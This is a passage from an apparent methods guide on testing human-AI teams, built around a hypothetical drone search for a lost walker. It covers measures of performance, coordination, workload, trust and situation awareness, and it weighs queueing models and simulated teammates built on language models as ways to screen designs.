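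The number of times control switches between operator and drones doesn't show how well they work together. Two operators might each have 12 switches in a search, six of them started by the drones. The first operator accepts all six, which come when several sightings have arrived at once. The second reverses five of the six within 10 seconds. Both teams have the same total, although the first is adapting well and the second is struggling over control. A low total is also ambiguous, because it can come from a calm search or from an operator who has given up reversing the drones' switches.

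The tester has to decide before the trials how quickly a switch must be undone to count as a reversal. A two-second limit would have been too short for the robot experiments, where the conflicts lasted longer than the software's pause. It's also worth running the switching software in the human-initiative condition without letting it act, and recording when it would have stepped in. If operators nearly always switch on their own within a few seconds of that moment, letting the drones switch will add little except opportunities for conflict.

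An operator who takes the choice back because a radio report has just placed the walker near the river is using the design as intended, so a reversal isn't necessarily a fault. To tell justified reversals from pointless struggles, a reviewer who doesn't know which side won each dispute can judge from what was known at the time which area the drone should have searched.

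## Measuring performance and coordination

A log of who took control can help explain a team's performance, but the tester first needs to measure that performance, which for most teams means speed, accuracy and safety. In the drone search, the tester could record how long the team takes to find the walker, how often the operator sends rescuers to the wrong place, and how often two drones nearly collide. As with recovery from failures, the tester should also count successes before a deadline, such as walkers found within 30 minutes, because a failed search has no finishing time.

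Many experiments combine such measures into a mission score. Suppose each search starts with 1,000 points and loses 10 for every minute and 100 for every wasted call-out (invented weights). One design takes 20 minutes and wastes no call-outs, and another takes 10 minutes and wastes one. Both score 800, but a rescue service with only one crew might strongly prefer the slower design. If the penalty for a wasted call-out were 200 points, the faster design would score only 700. The tester should therefore agree on the weights with the future users before the test, and report each measure as well as the total score.

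In *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019), pairs of participants photographed targets from a simulated uncrewed aircraft, with a hidden experimenter posing as a software pilot. The mission score fell when crews spent time in warning or alarm states and when they missed targets or photographed them slowly. A separate efficiency score covered only the work at the targets. It started at 1,000 and lost points for each second spent within range of a target, and 200 more for a missed target. Lematta sorted 19 crews into three groups by performance, so some gap between the groups was inevitable. The middle group nearly matched the best on efficiency (898 against 904) but trailed on the mission score (303 against 381), which suggests that keeping up at the targets made these crews do somewhat worse on the rest of the mission.

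### Comparing the team with the person and the machine alone

To judge whether a team was worth forming, researchers must compare its score with what the person and the machine each score alone. Suppose the project acquires better image software that can judge without help whether a marked shape is a person. In an invented test of 100 images, the operator alone is right 70 times, the software alone 85 times, and the two together 80 times. Researchers call the team's improvement over the operator alone "human augmentation". They reserve "synergy" for a team that beats both the person and the machine, which this one doesn't.

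Counting the operator's changes helps explain the loss. The software got 15 images wrong, and the operator corrected 6. But the operator also overruled the software on 11 images it had right, so the team's score was 85 + 6 − 11 = 80. The team can beat the software only if the operator corrects more answers than they spoil. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) formalizes this idea, tying synergy to how well each side corrects the other's errors. Across seven clinical datasets, it found that adding AI did not guarantee synergy.

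Human-AI teams often outperform the person alone but not the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If search times had a standard deviation of 6 minutes, a shortfall of 0.23 would make the team about 1.4 minutes slower.

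The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. One experiment in the collection used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the machine, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

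Most of those systems predate the current kind of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update restricted to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find the studies and extract results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so more than nine in ten could not show whether the team did worse than the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each automated stage, but the agreement with the earlier, manual analysis makes a large error less likely.

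Neither average can predict how a particular team will do, because the experiments varied so much. In the 2026 update, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the earlier average and found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned whether their decisions had been right. AI explanations were associated with synergy when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they did not. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the results. Still, if operators will get feedback in service, testers have reason to provide it in the simulator, because a test without it may understate how well people learn when to overrule the machine.

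If the tester waits for the results and then picks the better of person and machine as the baseline, the baseline will look slightly better than it should, because chance partly determines which one scores higher. Comparing the team with both the person alone and the machine alone avoids having to pick. Sometimes one of these baselines doesn't exist. The drones in the original project can't confirm a sighting, so they can't complete a search alone, but the tester can still compare how well they choose areas with and without the operator. Where the law requires a person to decide, the machine-alone result can't change who decides, but it does show how much the requirement reduces performance.

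### Measuring how well the members coordinate

Outcomes show that one team did better than another, but they rarely show why. Timings from the system's log can help explain the difference. The table gives an invented 100-second example.

| Seconds | Drone 2 | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | Searches area 3 | Checks another drone's image |
| 30–40 | Searches area 3 | Waits |
| 40–48 | Marks a shape and circles | Has not noticed the mark |
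| 48–70 | Circles | Checks the shape and rejects it |
| 70–75 | Circles, preparing to leave | Waits |
| 75–100 | Searches area 4 | Waits |

Three measures come straight from this log:

- Idle time is the share of the period in which a member does no productive work. The drone is idle from 40 to 75 seconds, or 35%. The operator is idle for 10 + 8 + 5 + 25 = 48 seconds, or 48%.
- Simultaneous activity is the share in which both work at once. This happens only in the first 30 seconds, so it is 30%.
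- Handover delay is the time between one member finishing a step and the other starting the next. Here the delays are 8 seconds before the operator starts checking and 5 before the drone resumes, an average of 6.5.

Handover delay is probably the most useful of the three measures for a designer because it identifies when the problem occurs. If the operator takes 8 seconds to notice a mark, a louder alert may help. Idle time is harder to interpret. An operator logged as waiting may be watching the video closely, and some spare time is useful when three sightings arrive together. Reducing the machine's idle time doesn't guarantee a faster team, as results from Blocks World for Teams showed. Simultaneous activity can be high because both members are doing the same job.

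To measure duplicated work, the tester divides the repeated work by all the work done. If the drones film 12 square kilometres in total but cover only 10 square kilometres of ground, 2 of the 12, or about 17%, were duplicated. Second passes that someone ordered, such as a closer look at a shape, should not count as duplication.

Information sent before anyone asks for it is a sign that team members anticipate each other's needs. To measure this, the tester first lists what each member needed and when, then counts how much of it arrived unasked. If the operator needed 20 pieces of information and 14 arrived unasked, 4 came only on request and 2 never came, the score is 14 ÷ 20 = 70%. Researchers often compare the number of messages that give information ("pushing") with the number that request it ("pulling"). This comparison is quicker because nobody has to list the needs, but a drone that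 reports its battery level every five seconds would score well even if nobody needed most of the reports.

### The synthetic-teammate experiments

These measures can give conflicting results, as they did in the experiment mentioned in the first section, which compared aircrews whose pilot was a novice, an expert or a software agent. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the experiment in detail. The crew communicated only by text chat. For each target, the navigator told the pilot where to go, the pilot and the photographer negotiated the altitude and airspeed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

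Thirty crews, ten of each kind, flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. The software pilot ran on a computer model of human cognition. The expert was an experimenter who followed a script for requesting information and passing it on at the right time. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
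| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with the software pilot had slightly higher mission scores than the novice crews, though the difference was not significant (p = .178). But they were significantly less efficient at the targets, and the software flew worse than the novices did. The mission score alone would not have shown these weaknesses. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude that the crews with the software matched the novice crews on the mission but not at the targets. With ten crews of each kind, "matched" means only that the experiment found no clear difference.

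Before it worked with people, the software averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software partners, which was above the human average. With human crewmates it averaged 608, and its score fell over the first four missions while the novices' scores rose.

In 4 of 50 missions, the software pilot stopped interacting with its crew altogether. Cooke and colleagues treated the scores for those missions as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates. That makes sense for studying how the software coordinates when it works, but people deciding whether to field it would want the breakdowns counted, since 8% is a high failure rate.

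The communication results are less clear than the scores. Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the software relied more on requesting information than on volunteering it, which fits their few status updates and repeated requests. But these crews asked about each other's status less often than the novice crews did, about 5.5 times against 14.2 in the first mission, and they also asked less often than the novices in the last. Asking less could mean that they had given up on getting an answer. The software also had trouble understanding free text, so its crews had a template for their messages, which may have changed how they communicated.

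The researchers also developed a coordination score based on timing. For each target, it divides the time from the navigator's information (I) to the photographer's feedback (F) by the time from the negotiation (N) to that feedback:

coordination score = (F − I) ÷ (F − N)

If the information arrives at 60 seconds, the negotiation happens at 100 and the feedback comes at 140, the score is 80 ÷ 40 = 2. If the information arrives late, at 110 seconds, the score is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. A score below 1 means the crew negotiated before it had the information. The score doesn't measure speed, because doubling every interval leaves it unchanged. The best value is also hard to determine. In an earlier experiment with 20 crews, those using text chat had lower scores than those using voice, but Cooke and colleagues warn that the lower scores show different coordination, not worse coordination.

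Later analyses looked at how regular the crews' communication was. One method records who sends a message in each minute and calculates how much of the pattern repeats. *Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* compared the three kinds of crew on the assumption that more regularity is not always better. Lematta reports that very rigid and very flexible crews did worse than those in between. This is a reasonable argument against simply maximising stability, but testers using this method should also look at the messages themselves, because a long silence also counts as a repeated pattern.

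### Situation awareness

A tester can measure what an operator knows by freezing the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanking the screens and asking questions. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique is the best-known version. Its questions cover what the operator has noticed ("Which drone is circling?"), what they understand ("Which area is least likely to hold the walker?") and what they expect ("Which drone will finish first?"). The simulator's records supply most of the right answers. With four drones, an operator who guesses will get a quarter of the "which drone" questions right on average, so a score of 40% on those is poor.

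Blanking the screens while questioning the operator turns the measure into a test of memory. In the drone project, an operator with the intent display can look up where drone 3 is going and has little reason to remember it. The display might therefore lower the score even though it makes the operator better informed. The tester can instead leave the screens on and time the answers, but a slow answer may only mean that the operator was busy.

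Freezing also interrupts the work and gives people a rest. After a few freezes, participants may start memorising what the questions cover. Varying the questions helps prevent this, and researchers can run some searches without freezes to see whether the interruptions change performance. Asking only after the search, as in the disputed nuclear study, avoids the interruption but requires participants to remember for longer.

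Testers can also stage an event and see whether the team deals with it. The aircrews met "roadblocks", such as a new target appearing in mid-mission. The odds of overcoming one were about four times as high for crews with the expert as for crews with a novice. This method has the advantage of measuring awareness in action, but a crew may notice a problem and still fail to solve it. The event also has to be noticeable. In a preparatory experiment, Cooke and colleagues temporarily cut communication between crew members, and most crews never realised because replies by text chat were slow anyway. In the main experiment, the crews' position triggered the roadblocks, so less successful crews met fewer of them. Triggering events at fixed times avoids this problem.

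### Workload

The NASA Task Load Index is a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the person thinks they did. A higher number means more load on every scale, so people who think they did poorly give a high number on the last one. The simplest overall score is the average of the six ratings. An operator who rates the scales 80, 10, 70, 60, 50 and 30 gets 300 ÷ 6 = 50.

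In the original version, the person also compares the scales in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and a scale's weight is the number of times it is picked. If the weights for the same six scales are 5, 0, 4, 3, 1 and 2, the score is (400 + 0 + 280 + 180 + 50 + 60) ÷ 15 ≈ 65. Both scores are valid, but comparing a 50 from one experiment with a 65 from another would be a mistake if the experiments used different versions. The aircrew researchers used a third version, with ratings from 1 to 5.

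A single workload score, like a mission score, can hide a trade-off. If letting the drones choose areas lowers time pressure from 70 to 40 but raises frustration from 50 to 80, the simple average doesn't change. A rating given at the end of a search also combines the quiet stretches with the busiest two minutes. Asking during the search would capture the peak but would add to the workload when it is already highest. Survey timing matters in longer tests too. Lematta describes workload surveys after the first and fifth of ten missions, but a simulated cyber-attack came in the tenth, so no rating covered the hardest event.

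Ratings also depend on what people believe about their teammate. In another preparatory experiment, Cooke and colleagues told half of 20 crews that their pilot was software, although all the pilots were people. Mission scores were almost identical, at 256 for the crews told this and 259 for the others. Yet by the last mission, the crews told their pilot was software reported less workload and rated the pilot as a better teammate. A tester who compares a software teammate with a human one should expect some difference in the ratings from the label alone.

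A second task can help check how much spare capacity the operator has without relying on opinion. The operator might have to answer a radio call every minute or so, and slower answers would suggest less spare capacity. Because the calls take up some of that capacity, every version of the design needs to be tested with the same calls. Calls that operators would also get in real work will disturb the main task least.

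### Trust

Trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I can rely on the drones". They are cheap to run and record people's opinions, which can help predict whether they will accept a system. But "trust" covers several things. An operator may trust the drones to fly safely but not to choose areas well. Slides published by the National Academies recommend measuring narrower concepts than trust in general, and measuring them in real time. However, asking an operator every few minutes whether the drones are reliable suggests that they may not be.

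Reliance is a behavior, and it can differ from what people report. Suppose the image software marks 40 shapes, of which 30 are people and 10 are not. The table shows two hypothetical operators.

| | Accepts of 30 correct marks | Accepts of 10 wrong marks | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 28 | 8 | 30 of 40 |
| Operator B | 27 | 1 | 36 of 40 |

Operator A accepts 90% of the software's marks and operator B accepts 70%. If a high acceptance rate counted as success, A would look better, although B relies on the software more sensibly. The tester therefore has to count acceptances of correct and wrong marks separately, and the test has to include enough wrong marks to make the count meaningful.

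Accepting a mark doesn't prove that an operator trusts the software. The operator may distrust it but have no time to check, or may agree because they saw the walker themselves. Asking for the operator's own judgment before showing the mark would settle this, but it would also make operators look harder at the image than they would in service. Doing this in a separate session with recorded images is less disruptive.

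People's opinions of their team can be unrelated to how well it performs. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* tested all-human, all-AI and mixed teams in a simulated emergency-response task. Participants' perceptions of how well their team shared an understanding of the work did not predict its performance, and the all-human teams did worse than the mixed ones. Lematta mentions an analysis in which better-performing aircrews trusted their pilot more, but those participants had seen their scores after every mission, so they may have trusted the pilot because the crew was doing well.

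### Coding messages with language models

Counting status updates or requests means that someone has to read every message and assign it to a category. People do this slowly and often disagree. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each label 10% of messages as requests and agree on 90% of messages. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44, which is only moderate agreement. In the main aircrew experiment, two observers reached a kappa of 0.77 when they tagged message types but only 0.36 when they rated teamwork quality. Crews with software pilots and crews with novice pilots received nearly equal teamwork ratings, but the low agreement between observers makes this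 weak evidence that their teamwork was equally good.

Language models can now label thousands of messages at little cost and without interrupting anyone. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, used one to label messages from three experiments in which one scientist directed a team of AI agents at an X-ray facility. The model sorted each message by its main purpose, such as an idea, a decision, a question or a status report, without information about who had sent it. Two runs with differently worded instructions produced closely matching labels (kappa of at least .86).

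The model's original labels agreed with those of two models from a different company at .68 to .71. Agreement with people was much lower. On a sample of 60 messages, the model agreed with two human raters at .44 and .48, about as closely as the raters agreed with each other (.47).

The gap between .86 and .44 looks worse than it is. Luthra and colleagues deliberately chose 17 of the 60 sampled messages because the model had labeled them inconsistently, so its two sets of labels matched on at most 43, or 72%. Even so, matching labels show only that a model is consistent. Similar models may also interpret the instructions in a way that people don't. The model labeled 90% of the sampled ideas, decisions, findings and corrections as involving interpretation or judgment, while the two human raters labeled 65% and 49% that way. The written rule was to apply the label if a message contained any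 interpretation, but the people tended to apply it only if the message was mostly interpretation. The model arguably followed the rule more closely, but a reader who saw only the 90% figure could easily misunderstand it.

When comparing designs, a tester can tolerate some labelling errors if they affect every design equally, but they may not. Drones' fixed-format messages are easier to label than a hurried operator's half-sentences, so a design in which the operator writes more would get more errors. The safest check is for two people to label a random sample from each condition, without knowing which condition it came from, and for the tester to see whether the difference between the designs remains. Luthra and colleagues made a similar check across their three experiments. Labels from the model, a human rater and the other company's models all showed discussion shifting from running the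 equipment towards methods and science after the first experiment. That trend is more trustworthy than the individual percentages. Merging categories that raters confuse also helps. With four broad groups of purposes, agreement between the two human raters rose from .47 to .60.

### Matching measures to questions

A project should choose one primary measure for each question that matters to the design, and a second to check whether the first is misleading. It doesn't need every measure in this section. The table lists these pairs for the drone search.

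| Question | Primary measure | Check on it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team do the job? | Share of walkers found within 30 minutes | Wasted call-outs and near-collisions, reported separately |
| Is the team better than its members? | Team's result against the person alone and the machine alone | Number of machine errors the operator fixed and right answers they spoiled |
| Do handovers cost time? | Average handover delay | Whether shorter delays go with faster searches |
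| Do members repeat each other's work? | Share of ground filmed twice | Whether anyone ordered the second pass |
| Do members anticipate each other's needs? | Share of needed information that arrives unasked | Whether the recipient used it |
| Does the operator know what is going on? | Answers when the simulation freezes | Response to a staged event in a search without freezes |
| Is the workload manageable? | NASA Task Load Index, scale by scale | Time taken to answer radio calls |
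| Does the operator rely on the software sensibly? | Acceptance of correct and wrong marks, counted separately | The operator's own judgment of the same images without marks |
| What do members use messages for? | Labels from a language model | Labels from two people on a sample from each condition |

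## Screening designs with simulated operators

Researchers can eliminate some designs before recruiting participants by calculating or simulating how an operator would cope with them. The methods range from simple arithmetic to using language models to simulate whole teams.

A constructive simulation can still use the project's real software for the machine's side. Holland, Whitaker and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation* because a simplified copy of an AI system would not perform like the original. For the drone search, the real programs would choose areas and mark shapes in old footage.

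### How many machines one person can manage

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can keep productively employed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from the neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how much attention it then needs:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

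Suppose a search drone works unattended for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention (invented figures). Fan-out is 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4, because the operator can give three other drones 30 seconds each while the first works alone.

Engineers can measure neglect time without an operator by giving the machine random goals and timing how long it keeps making progress. In real use the time may be shorter, because people step in early when they see trouble coming or don't trust the machine. Interaction time is harder to measure because most of it is thinking, which nobody can see. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead calculate interaction effort from measurements of fan-out and the machines' activity time.

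A higher fan-out doesn't always mean a better design. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, but the job then takes longer. Extra robots also don't help when there isn't enough work for them, as when four drones have only two areas left to search. Each added robot gives the operator more to remember, which tends to lengthen every interaction.

The basic formula also assumes that the operator attends to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that machines spend waiting, either because the operator is busy with another machine or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

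fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 15 seconds on average, fan-out falls to 90 ÷ 45 + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell applied this to a simulated military mission in which one operator supervised four uncrewed aircraft. Including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice that an aircraft needed them. Predicted capacity fell by 36% even in a highly automated version where operators only handled exceptions. The result is an upper limit on how many aircraft a person can control, so a fan-out of 2 is a good reason to drop a four-aircraft design, but a fan-out of 4 doesn't show that the operator can manage four.

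### Why irregular demands need a queueing simulation

The second formula requires a waiting time, but the wait depends on how many drones are flying, which is the number the project is meant to determine. The table shows how the wait grows with the number of drones in the invented case if the 90 and 30 seconds are averages and the actual times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. It assumes that the operator notices each request for help immediately and handles requests in the order they arrive.

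| Drones | Average wait for the operator | Time the operator is busy | Drones working at any moment, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 seconds | 47% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 18 seconds | 65% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 31 seconds | 79% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 49 seconds | 89% | 2.7 |

Four drones with perfectly regular timing would take turns without waiting, and three would be working at every moment. When the timing is irregular, each drone waits half a minute on average, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. The operator is idle only when no drone needs help, so that time can't be used to shorten the waits.

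With these waits, the formula gives a fan-out of 3.4 if the tester measured the wait with two drones and 2.5 if the tester measured it with four. The share of time the operator is busy is a useful second check. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped considerably once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. The operator stays under that limit with three drones but exceeds it with four.

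Standard queueing equations are enough for this table because the example is simple. They become difficult or useless if a possible sighting goes ahead of routine requests, if a drone with a low battery can't wait, or if three drones tend to report together. A simulation handles all three cases. The program draws a random working time for each drone, puts the drone in the queue when that time runs out, and has the simulated operator pick the next drone according to a rule. It then draws an attention time and sends the drone back to work. After thousands of simulated searches, the tester can see how often a drone waits more than two minutes, which may matter more than the average wait.

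Simulation also helps when the machines are of different types. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulated mission in which one operator supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. A single fan-out number would mean little for this mission, because the three types need attention at different intervals and for different lengths of time.

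### Predicting whether the operator notices a failure

A queueing model can include a delay before the operator notices a problem, but someone has to supply its length. Christopher Wickens and Angelia Sebok developed a model that estimates such delays from where people look. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes four influences on the chance that an operator looks at a particular display:

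chance of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much the display stands out, and effort is how far the eyes must move to reach it. Expectancy is how often the operator expects something to change there, and value is how much the display matters to the task. Suppose, for illustration, that these add up to 5 for the drone map, 4 for the videos and 1 for a small status panel. If the operator looks at each in proportion to its score, the panel gets one look in ten. With two-second looks, an error that shows only on the panel would go unseen for about 20 seconds on average. Automation can lengthen this delay by giving the operator less reason to look at the display where its errors appear.

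The researchers tested the model with a simulated version of a NASA robot arm. Participants steered the arm by hand, followed a guidance line on the screen, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. They practiced for hours and then completed six trials without an error. In the seventh trial, wrong coordinates led the arm into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards failed. The model predicted how often people in each condition would hit something or come too close, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual rates.

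The correlation comes from only three conditions, and three unrelated pairs of numbers would produce one at least that strong, positive or negative, about 16% of the time. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted rates are right. If a model predicts failure rates of 10%, 20% and 30% and the real ones are 40%, 60% and 80%, the correlation is a perfect 1. The people tested did worse than the model predicted. Wickens suggests that they sometimes looked at the right display without taking in what it showed. A project could reasonably use such a model to rank displays by how likely operators are to miss an error, but not to promise that operators will catch 90% of errors.

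### A simulation of trust

Agent-based simulations give each simulated person and machine its own rules and let them interact. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated five people and five robots doing tasks together for about 33 hours of simulated time. Trust rose and fell with what the people saw the robots do and what the robots communicated. Kalluri ran each of five scenarios 50 times.

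| Scenario | Robot reliability | Starting trust (0 to 100) | Final trust | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | 50.8% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | 63.8% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | 50.9% |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | 33.4% |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | 57.0% |

In Kalluri's simulation, operators trusted the robots most in the scenario where the robots performed worst, and least where they performed best. Kalluri concludes that trust and performance can diverge and warns that people may keep trusting unreliable robots. Both may be true of real teams, but the simulation is weak evidence for either. The final trust scores follow the starting scores, which Kalluri set at 70 for the unreliable robots and 20 for the most reliable ones. Task success rises with reliability because the program sets a robot's chance of success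 from its reliability. Running every scenario from the same starting trust would show whether the model itself produces overtrust.

More runs can't solve this problem. Fifty repetitions average out the program's random variation, but every run uses the same assumptions. For the same reason, the very small p-values in a larger set of 2,430 runs show only that the program's settings affect its output.

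Kalluri did compare some of the model's results with a meta-analysis of research on trust in robots. Four of the model's eight correlations between trust and factors such as reliability or the person's expertise fell within the meta-analysis's 95% confidence intervals. The correlation for reliability was very close (0.59 against 0.60 in the meta-analysis), but the one for experience with robots was far too weak (0.06 against 0.22). The model ranked the eight factors in roughly the right order (rank correlation 0.833). However, some of the model's settings, including how quickly trust grows, came from the same meta-analysis, so the check partly shows that the tuning worked. It also didn't cover the five scenarios.

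The model also missed one of its targets. Kalluri gave each failure 1.5 times the effect of a success and expected total losses of trust to be about 1.5 times total gains, but they were 0.07 to 0.55 times as large. Much of this gap may simply reflect successes outnumbering failures, though Kalluri presents it as a discovery about when losses outweigh gains. With nine successes for every failure, the ratio would be 1.5 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.17. At 30% reliability, with seven failures for every three successes, the same calculation gives 3.5, yet the simulation produced 0.53. Most of the trust gained at that reliability probably came from something other than successful tasks, such as the robots' messages. A project would need evidence that real operators gain trust this way before relying on the result.

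### Language models as team members

Language models can play team members without a programmer writing a rule for every situation. In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025) compared such teams with human teams. The human data came from an experiment in the video game Minecraft, where teams of three searched for 35 victims. A medic stabilised critical victims, an engineer cleared blocked paths, and a transporter carried victims to the hospital. Almutairi and colleagues ran 20 simulations of this task, then gave the simulated members a questionnaire adapted from the human one.

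The simulated members rated their teams lower than people did on all six measures. The gaps were widest for coordination and leadership and narrowest for trust. But the researchers had told the simulated members to trust their teammates highly in ten runs and little in the other ten, so the average trust rating may simply reflect those instructions.

The comparison also used only questionnaire answers, so it doesn't show whether the simulated teams behaved like the human ones. A user of the system said that the simulated members' interview answers "didn't always match what they did". Testers would get more use from comparing how many victims the teams rescued, how long they took and how often they searched the same room twice.

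Another experiment by Almutairi and colleagues suggests how this kind of screening could mislead. They stopped the simulated members from talking in a simpler version of the task, where every member was a transporter. The team still rescued all 35 victims and took slightly fewer steps (718 against 731, with three runs each). In this simulation, a display that improved communication would seem worthless, even if it helped people whose work depended on talking to each other. The system ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Newer models may behave more like people, but only a new comparison with people can establish that. Almutairi and colleagues say their system is not a substitute for experiments with people.

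*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) used simulated people to compare ways of organising a team. An AI agent worked on 38 archaeological data problems over 1,482 sessions, either alone or with one or two simulated people. One simulated person was told to concentrate on the data, and the other to check the wording and evidence. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

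| Team | No added structure | Shared record and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent alone | 0.71 | Not applicable |
| With the data specialist | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| With the researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| With both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The added structure had two parts. Before starting, the team made a shared record of who knew what and what evidence the answer needed. It also decided which actions required approval and from whom. The three-member team did better with both parts than with only the shared record (0.69) or only approvals (0.64). The approvals-only version used fixed approval rules.

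The rise from 0.63 to 0.76 is promising, but the difference between 0.76 and the agent's own 0.71 is much less certain because each average has a standard error of about 0.05. The experiment also can't show how much a real expert would add. The simulated people ran on the same language model as the agent and differed only in their instructions, so they brought a different focus but no knowledge that the agent lacked. The structured three-member teams also sent 18 messages per session instead of 6, and reading that many might tire real people in a way it doesn't tire simulated ones.

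Kotalwar and colleagues did not compare their simulated people with real ones. They cite earlier work reporting that similar simulated collaborators reproduced important patterns in human behaviour, but acknowledge that the simulated people may have quirks of their own. They see simulation as a way to find hypotheses and promising changes before human studies. For the drone search, designers might simulate ten ways of deciding who confirms a sighting, then test the best two with operators.

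### Machine partners trained on simulated people

Some researchers train a machine partner with simulated people because training by trial and error takes far more games than volunteers could play. They then test the partner with real people to see whether any advantage it had over rival partners in simulation remains.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested a program with simulated and human teammates in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and deliver meals together. The program learned to recognise different styles of play among simulated teammates and adapt to each one. With new simulated teammates, it averaged 431 points, against 323 and 195 for two other programs. It also scored significantly higher than both in an online experiment with 119 people, each of whom played three four-minute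 rounds with different partners. People found it more trustworthy and smoother to work with than the weaker of the other two programs.

The overall ranking therefore held up with people. The simulation had also predicted an exception. In a kitchen layout with a strict division of labour, the new program scored only 28 points, while the otherwise weakest rival scored 70. The human experiment included that layout, but the reported comparison combines it with two others, so it can't show whether the exception held up. A project choosing a partner for one particular job would need the result for that kind of job more than the average.

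In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) trained a program to steer a team towards patterns of cooperation that had worked well before. They tested it with three kinds of teammate: simulated players like those used in training, language models with different personalities, and 30 people. Ten of the people played alone with the program, and the other 20 played with it in pairs. Readers can therefore check how well each kind of simulation predicted the human result.

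The table shows how much better the new program did than a rival trained with deliberately varied simulated teammates. In this layout, players must pass ingredients along a chain before they earn any points.

| Teammates | One teammate and the machine | Two teammates and the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated players like those in training | 16.5% better | 17.1% better |
| Language models | 106.8% better | 75.8% better |
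| People | 15.9% better | No significant difference |

With one teammate, both simulations correctly predicted which program would win, but the language models overestimated its advantage almost sevenfold. The simpler simulated players came very close, although with ten participants that could be luck. With two teammates, both simulations predicted a clear gain that the human data did not confirm. Ten human teams are too few to rule out a 17% gain, but a 76% gain should have been easier to detect.

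In the human experiment, Sheng and Paleja compared the new program with two rivals, and it did significantly better in four of the twelve comparisons across all layouts and team sizes. The game advanced only after every player had acted, so nobody had to hurry. A design that did well under these conditions might still perform poorly in a drone search, where the walker's condition worsens while the operator thinks.

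### From simulation to a test with people

A screening model is more trustworthy if it can predict data its builders did not use to set it up. The drone project might take its 90 and 30 seconds from recordings of operators flying two drones, then predict the wait with four. The queueing model above predicts 31 seconds. If separate recordings of operators with four drones show an average of 34, the model is probably good enough for screening. If they show 60, the model has left something out, perhaps the time operators take to notice that a drone needs help. Adjusting the model until it gives 60 would not count as a successful prediction, so the project would need a third set of recordings to test the adjusted version.

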